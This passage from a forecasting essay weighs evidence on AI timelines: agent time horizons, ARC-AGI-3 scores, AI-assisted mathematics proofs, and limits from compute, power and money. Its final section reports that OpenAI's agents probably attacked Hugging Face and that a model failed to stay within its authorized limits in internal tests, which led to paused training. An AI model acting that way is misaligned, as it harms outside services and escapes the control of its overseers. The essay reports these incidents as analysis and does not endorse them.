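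In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that these records refute the famous charts. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible instructions and faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark scores imply horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

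The benchmark side of his comparison is less certain than it looks because he infers those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. If the rule is off by ten points for the newest models, the gap changes by a factor of four.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how human time is measured. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, and if it assumes researchers who already know the code, its tasks will look much shorter than METR's. Differences as large as those METR found in its own code would explain a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Naam accepts that benchmark times could be up to ten times too long. Stricter standards for finished work could explain some of the rest.

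Naam's slow growth and OpenAI's doubled success rate can both be true because they describe different parts of the curve. The table below comes from fitting the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating every task in a group as if its length were the geometric midpoint of the group's range.

| Horizon in OpenAI's research | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
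|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 51 min | about 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| At 80% success | about 13 min | about 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% row is only an illustration, since it extends the curve to much shorter tasks than OpenAI's two groups contain. Its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. But the difference between the rows comes from OpenAI's own numbers. Success rates rose by a little over 20 percentage points in both groups, but the longer tasks started from a lower rate, so their odds of success grew more, by a factor of about 3.6 against 2.9 for the shorter tasks. This flattened the curve, which moved a long way at 50% and hardly at all at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown the same pattern on METR's tests, with a record 50% horizon and an 80% horizon about equal to those of older models.

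Even at a 50% success rate, the horizon in this calculation doubles more slowly than METR's. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by almost 4 over seven months, while OpenAI's grew by a factor of about 2.6. This supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing, though the growth looks modest at 50% and large only at 80%.

Changes in what researchers delegate could overturn that conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. The success rates overstate progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, and understate it if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder work. The figures also cover only seven months at one company. Google has published figures for only one period,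 which is too little to compute a trend.

An agent can be useful long before it is reliable. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep coding agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time still saves work if someone can check its results quickly. It saves much less when mistakes are hard to see. OpenAI's researchers reported that seemingly finished work sometimes needed substantial correction.

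### From a gap to a delay

If the gap stays at a factor of 33, a forecaster can convert it into a delay. Thirty-three is about 2^5, so the horizon in real work is about five doublings behind the benchmark. At 3.6 months per doubling, it reaches each level 18 months later. Someone who had based a forecast on METR's chart would only need to move every date a year and a half later.

If the gap is growing, progress in real work is slower than progress on the benchmark, so no fixed delay can correct for it. The next table starts both real-work columns at 16 minutes and the benchmark at 33 times that. The benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and so does the real-work horizon if the gap is constant. For a growing gap, the assumed doubling time in real work is twice as long, at 7.2 months, which is between the 5 and 19 months in the previous table.

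| Time until the 80% horizon reaches | Benchmark | Real work, constant gap | Real work, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | already there | 18 months | 35 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 15 months | 33 months | 67 months |

In the last column, the delay grows from about three years for day-long tasks to more than four years for month-long ones. A delay that long would matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to transform research in 2027. Most skeptics would still consider this fast progress, since agents would be doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability in less than six years. Naam's data are therefore much stronger evidence against the shortest timelines than for the longest ones.

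### Whether a doubling means anything

These calculations treat every doubling as an equal step. Lewis objected in August 2026 that no scale of ability has meaningful units. An extra meter is the same length wherever one adds it, but going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon may not take the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. Under Naam's rule of thumb, every five points on the Epoch index go with one doubling of the horizon, so models that form a straight line on the index form an exponential curve when plotted by horizon. The data don't favor either shape, so the claim that AI ability is "growing exponentially" partly reflects the choice of scale.

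A forecaster can answer this objection with a defined event, a scale on which progress has been steady, and a reason to place the event at a certain point on that scale. Hours of human work are a useful scale because people know roughly how long real jobs take, whereas nobody knows how many index points a job requires. But the past rate can continue only if later steps on the scale are similar enough to earlier ones.

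Equal proportional increases in time horizon haven't always been equally hard for AI to achieve on METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

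That finding makes recent progress look more impressive, though it may sound like support for the skeptics. In Lee's summary of METR's estimates, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. Most of that rise was within the easy range. The horizon then rose to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, entirely within the harder range, doubling about every three and a half months. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. But even at 5 hours, the doubling time would be just under five months, still shorter than in the earlier period.

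Fithian's result also means that some of the short horizons are unreliable. At task lengths where difficulty barely changes with length, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon by a large factor. Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls in that range, as do Naam's 16 and 9 minutes, though Fithian studied only METR's tasks and the pattern may not hold for the companies' work. Success rates for tasks of a fixed length, like the ones OpenAI publishes, don't have this problem. They would be a better basis for judging whether the gap is growing, provided that OpenAI also showed how the mix of tasks had changed.

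## Whether current AI systems lack abilities that more training will not supply

Many skeptics say language models do better on tests than at real work because they lack some ability that human workers have. If the skeptics are right, timelines depend on when somebody invents a way to supply that ability. Forecasters can roughly extrapolate the effects of more chips and data, but they can't predict the date of an invention that way.

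The claim that AI can't do something yet is much weaker than the claim that more training won't fix it, and only the second gives a reason to expect a long delay. People easily confuse the two because the usual evidence for the second is a task that current models fail at. In 2026, models succeeded at several tasks that had been used as evidence in this way.

### Handling novelty

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system learns something new. A model can acquire a skill by training on a huge number of similar examples. If language models mostly reuse patterns from their training data, they should fail at tasks unlike anything in that data, however large the dataset gets.

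ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests this with turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The score for each level is

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1,

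where a is the number of actions the AI takes and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The best score was 0.37%, or 0.5% after ARC Prize revised its figures. The models were mostly failing to solve the games, rather than solving them slowly. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI at five times the human count, so under the squared formula any level it finished would earn at least 4%. Under that rule, a model scoring 0.5% finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

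OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

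Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) tested similar memory features on Sol. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so most of the gain from 7.8% to 99.9% would come from the newer model.

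A harness can make a test meaningless if people build their own solutions into it. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as supplying general-purpose memory and no advice about particular games. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

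The claim that language models can't handle novelty has therefore failed, at least for games like these. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in March that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, so he can hardly dismiss the result. But neither September score shows that Astra is AGI. Every game has a definite way to win, and the player soon sees what each action does. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, which would make the test less novel than it looks.

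The claim that AI needs far more examples than people do has held up better. A forum post from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 as much. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this claim because its formula counts only actions in the game, not training. Learning quickly after training matters more to an employer, however, because a company can train a model once and run many copies.

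### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel used to doubt that AGI was near partly because AI models don't learn on the job. Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint in his 2025 interview with Patel, where he put AGI about a decade away. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the company normally freezes them before release. The model can use information it encounters during a task, but it starts the next task without that information unless software has saved it.

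The gap between Astra's two scores came from memory, which suggests that better storage of past work can substitute for some of the learning that Patel and Karpathy found missing, with no change to the weights. But a puzzle game is very different from a job, where someone accumulates years of experience and has to judge which lessons still apply. A fair test would give a model and a new hire the same position for six months and compare how much each improved.

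Karpathy's interview predates all the results in this section, and his views may have changed since. In *Grant Sanderson*, a July 2026 interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel was already arguing that AI's rapid progress in mathematics would show what to expect in other fields.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun objects that a language model trained to predict the next word gets most of its knowledge of the physical world from descriptions. People learn that a glass pushed off a table will fall before they can read. In 2022 he proposed an internal model that would learn from observation to predict the consequences of actions, so that a machine could compare its options before acting.

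ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. That counts against the broad claim that a language model can't build a model of its surroundings and plan with it. It is much weaker evidence about physical work, because the games were turn-based and physical conditions can change while a system is deciding what to do. The November 2025 post argued that AI couldn't learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text, and that more computing power would not solve this open research problem.

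Robots doing housework in homes they have never seen would test LeCun's claim properly. Until robots do this well, his doubt is a reason to forecast later dates for any event that includes manual work, but it gives little reason to do so for software.

### Reliable reasoning

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks learn statistical patterns, whereas reliable reasoning requires applying rules exactly, even in unfamiliar cases. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day the model was released, he called it impressive and said he felt vindicated by its use of symbolic models of games. He considered it unknown how robust that ability was, and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

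He was right that symbols would help. But ARC Prize describes Astra as developing its shorthand by itself. If so, the result also suggests that training can supply some of what engineers would have to build into the hybrid systems he recommends. Outsiders can't settle this because, as he complains, OpenAI has said little about how the system works.

His doubt about robustness still stands. In OpenAI's own research, the 80% horizon seems to have barely moved in 2026 while the 50% horizon grew quickly. Mathematicians work around this kind of unreliability by letting a model make any number of mistakes and having a separate program reject every step that doesn't follow.

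### Discovery in mathematics

The November 2025 post also asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying in January 2026 that models were at about the level of a contest problem, but that assessment was out of date by May.

On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians believed that grid-like arrangements were close to the best possible, but the model found better ones. According to *The Unlit Proof* (Perera, 2026), Litt helped verify the proof for OpenAI, and nine mathematicians wrote a shorter version that they had checked themselves. People supplied the question and made the proof readable, but OpenAI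 credits the model with the central idea.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that a mathematician soon got a publicly available model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. This is a good reason not to treat the proof as evidence of a leap in OpenAI's newer model. It doesn't support the claim that AI can't discover anything, since it suggests that a second model could make the same discovery.

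In August an early version of Astra solved ten more open problems, including one about how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, so the ten are a selection.

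OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. thezvi's *AI #189* counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems among them, with an average of about three hours of computing per question. Individually, these results deserve less weight because mathematicians still had thousands of pages to work through in late November. The same caution applies to results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says OpenAI solved the famous problem about these equations in September. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

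The best-checked result is also the most famous. On the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It says that apart from a known set of exceptions, all of them lie on a single line. This would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

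1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

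In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. His checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed that the code for the Riemann hypothesis stated the real problem, contrary to a Hindustan Times report that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed this for either problem.

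Alpöge's and Claude's individual contributions are much less certain than the proof. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then overtook him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, for example, that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. He admits that he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used. All of this comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. It is good evidence that a specialist and a model can solve such a problem together, but weaker evidence that the model could have done it alone. OpenAI's May result, on a much smaller problem, is better evidence of what a model can do without a specialist guiding it.

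Some mathematicians object that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. That may change, since Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the proof to about 300,000 lines and that leading mathematicians were starting to understand it. AI can now make discoveries, whether or not it can explain them.

A narrower doubt about discovery remains, because every problem here was either already famous or chosen by someone, and a proof could settle it. The ability to invent new concepts is harder to test, since mathematicians may take decades to find out whether a concept is worthwhile. Physics has a further obstacle, which is that a consistent theory can still fail an experiment. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory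 of gravity, though one failure at a problem nobody has solved proves little.

### Work that no program can check

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can grade a huge number of attempts. Training needs many attempts because a single success or failure is weak evidence of how good a method is. To distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, a developer needs roughly 400 attempts with each method (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

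A proof checker can deliver 800 verdicts quickly, but a company comparing two ways to enter a foreign market would need 800 launches and might wait years for the results. Vague feedback makes the comparison harder. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time at random, the two methods appear to succeed 54% and 50% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 2,400 attempts each. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, more attempts don't help. For example, if the judge always prefers confident answers, the model just learns to sound confident.

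Measured progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of a speedup on three of four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so Epoch warns that the speedup may be less general than it looks.

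The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for those conditions. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so if Epoch's explanation is right, automatic scoring is not enough for a speedup, and the training also has to resemble the test. The evidence is thin, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

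*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the most complete argument on this point. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He argues that models become good at what they practice, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. A model that has read a lot of strategy advice for a board game, for example, learns to write plausible advice but doesn't necessarily learn to win. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

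Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, since an isolated lab couldn't tell whether its simulated customers behaved like real ones, and some facts about what people want don't exist until someone offers them a product. Automated researchers might try to invent a method for learning on the job, but Reed argues that they would need a wide range of real problems to find out whether it worked. AI companies would therefore have to put their models to work across the economy, slowly and expensively, to make them good at most of the work done there.

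The argument depends on training in one skill doing little to improve others. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single observed failure. Reed's view is also supported by Patel, who once asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against the argument, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

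Even if Reed is right, the delay could be short. Companies are already deploying agents widely, and every failure customers report is potential training data. Labs can also have their AI systems practice on the labs' own research, so his argument gives little reason to doubt that AI will speed up AI research. He presents some of his claims as guesses, and he still expects the world in 50 years to look nothing like today's.

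| Claim about current AI | Status in late November 2026 | What would test the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It can't handle novel problems | Failed for games with a clear way to win | Unfamiliar work with vague goals |
| It can't learn on the job | Weakened: better memory helps within a game | Six months in one job, beside a new hire |
| It has no model of the world | Weakened for simple games, standing for physical work | Robots in unfamiliar homes |
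| Its reasoning is unreliable | Standing where nothing checks the steps | High success rates on ordinary work |
| It can't make discoveries | Failed in mathematics | A new theory that experiments later confirm |
| Its skills don't carry over from checkable tasks | Open | A job for which nobody trained it |

Most of the tests in the last column would take months or years, for the same reason that the work is hard to train on. Forecasters will therefore learn about progress on this work later than about progress in mathematics, even with early efforts such as METR's judgment tasks. A shortage of good results will thus be weak evidence that the ability is missing.

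## Whether compute, power and money will limit progress

AI companies have improved their models partly by using several times more compute each year, and they can't do that for long in a world economy that grows by about 3%. Skeptics who make this argument expect progress to slow even if more training can supply the abilities that current models lack. Wiblin expects the slack in chips, power and staff to run out by about 2032, and says the next step might then be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train.

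### The inputs and their limits

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training compute, which companies seldom disclose.

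The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the supply grew 2.6-fold in a year, so these developers can keep up their pace only by taking a larger share. They have room to do this because most AI compute goes to other uses, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they hold a quarter of the supply, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, progress from added compute would then continue at about 70% of its earlier rate, which would make forecast dates later.

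Money could run short sooner. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the program. About $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion is for data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the rest, which will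 be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

The Information reached the opposite conclusion in its write-up of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power. It called capital the main bottleneck and put the cost of data centers by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. Both conclusions could be right, since these companies may find it harder to borrow than Anthropic does with Google and Broadcom backing it. But $7 trillion is about 140 times the debt in Epoch AI's example, and the guarantors also profit from AI, so a fall in AI revenue could hurt them and the borrower at the same time.

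Access to electricity limits data centers more than its price does. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner could afford to pay much more for power. Sites that already have a large grid connection are scarce, which is one reason Anthropic's partners are building at five places at once. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data center will be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee until the second half of 2027. It expects the size of the largest data center to return to its earlier growth trend by early 2028.

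Memory chips may be a tighter limit for agents. To produce each token, an AI chip has to read the model's weights and the stored context from memory, and its processors often sit idle during the read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated what Nvidia's Blackwell chips could do if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. They could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is closer to what an agent needs on a long task.

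The same analysis estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and demand for tokens roughly tenfold. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, less than half the estimated growth in demand. Customers had noticed a shortage by April, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage limits and outages at Anthropic.

How much a memory shortage matters depends on which event is being forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. That is probably too few to give every office worker in the world an agent, but far more than the number of people who do AI research. A shortage would therefore delay wide adoption more than it would delay the automation of AI research.

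Data has no single growth rate, because developers can now make much of their own. The supply of human writing is finite, but reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. Most of those attempts fail, and a model may produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from reinforcement learning as from predicting the next word of a text. Developers can therefore get around a shortage of data, but they need far more compute.

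### Why reinforcement learning was cheap

Ord distinguishes two ways that reasoning models use extra compute. A developer can do more reinforcement learning before releasing a model, or let the model think longer whenever someone uses it. The developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but longer thinking makes every use more expensive.

Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which in Ord's example took about 30 times as many tokens, so the new abilities cost about 30 times as much to use. Wiblin mentions agents that cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer, and hardly anyone would pay ten times that for somewhat better work.

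The alternative is to train more, and Ord thinks this works poorly. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Thinking 100 times longer raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The results for o3 and GPT-5 fit the same pattern.

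Reinforcement learning was still good value because it started as such a small part of the budget. In the table, the cost of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text, is set at 1. Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the row above.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
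| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A stage that starts at 1% of the total budget can grow tenfold twice before it costs as much as everything else. Each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, but the added cost rises from 9% of the total budget for the first increase to several times that budget for later ones.

In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point, and a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached it. He expected that 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning would bring perhaps another jump or two, after which the cheap gains would end. He guessed that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centers and using five years of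 the world's electricity.

This skeptical argument is better than most because it explains the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 and also predicts a slowdown. Its weak point is the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord took the figure from a few points on charts whose axes lacked numbers. In one smaller-scale experiment, a better training method more than doubled the slope of the line relating performance to training compute. If OpenAI has achieved the same since o1, a 100-fold increase in training compute would now produce the gain that Ord thought required a 10,000-fold increase, and training would be as good a use of extra compute as longer thinking.

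### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new abilities tend to arrive with high running costs, but it doubts that the costs stay high. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. A 30-fold increase in running costs would be offset in about 18 to 25 months at these rates.

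Prices per token are a poor way to check this, because people pay for finished work. The cost of a successful result is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate,

and these can move in different directions. Epoch AI had found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It now considers this weak evidence, since the comparison left out reasoning models and their longer answers.

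FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, gives a better comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. The price per token must therefore have nearly tripled.

The newest models are still expensive to use. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, about 60% more than for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Astra scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's own index of model ability. This supports Ord's expectation that better performance would cost more, but not his explanation, because Astra used fewer tokens than Sol and OpenAI charged more for each one. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's score at $7.63 per task, so the choice of company affected the cost more than the upgrade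 from Sol to Astra did.

Old abilities are getting cheaper, while the newest ones cost more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a large set of past prices. Epoch AI adds that prices may fall more slowly in future because very small models may never make good agents. It also says that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

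For a forecast, Ord's cost argument therefore implies a delay of perhaps two years between AI's first success at some kind of work and its routine use. It implies a much smaller delay to the first success itself. An AI company that wants to automate its own research can pay the high early price, especially if the alternative is an expensive human researcher.

### Whether progress has slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available test of the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a formula borrowed from educational testing:

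expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the scores together. On one of the ARC-AGI tests, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, it needs about 35. The numbers mean nothing by themselves, as Epoch AI warns, but a change in the slope over time shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

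The best score has risen at nearly the same rate since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. No model beat Fable 5 in July or August, but Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September, which makes the rate since GPT-5 about 16 points a year.

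So the index shows no slowdown through September 2026. A recent slowdown could have gone undetected, because six months of progress at half the usual rate would leave the record only 3.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the 90% interval around Fable 5's score extends about three points either way. Acceleration is also hard to rule out. In April, Epoch AI found that several curves with steadily increasing growth fit the data about as well as separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

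In early 2026, one forecaster made the skeptical prediction more specific, expecting the doubling time of METR's time horizons to start lengthening that year and return to the old seven months in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months does not show any lengthening yet. The forecast covers another year, though, and the forecaster had also allowed that progress might speed up.

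The steady trend is stronger evidence against an early slowdown than against Ord's reasoning. Companies may have made reinforcement learning more efficient, as Epoch AI suggested, or found something new to scale, as Wiblin half expected. Either would be a good reason to expect the trend to last. But they may also have sustained it by spending three or four times more each year, and the index doesn't adjust for cost. In that case, companies have yet to reach the limits on chips and money. A forecaster could account for this possibility by considering a fall to 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. An ability 30 points above today's best model would then take five years to arrive instead of about two.

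### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 two of the leading ones did. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it was pausing other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

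Some executives want a more general slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators at AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

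Many technical forecasts leave all this out because they ask when AI could reach some level if companies went as fast as they could. The answer may be correct and still be too early as a prediction of what will happen. To allow for pauses, a forecaster can combine the two cases:

chance by year T = (1 − q) × F(T) + q × F(T − d),

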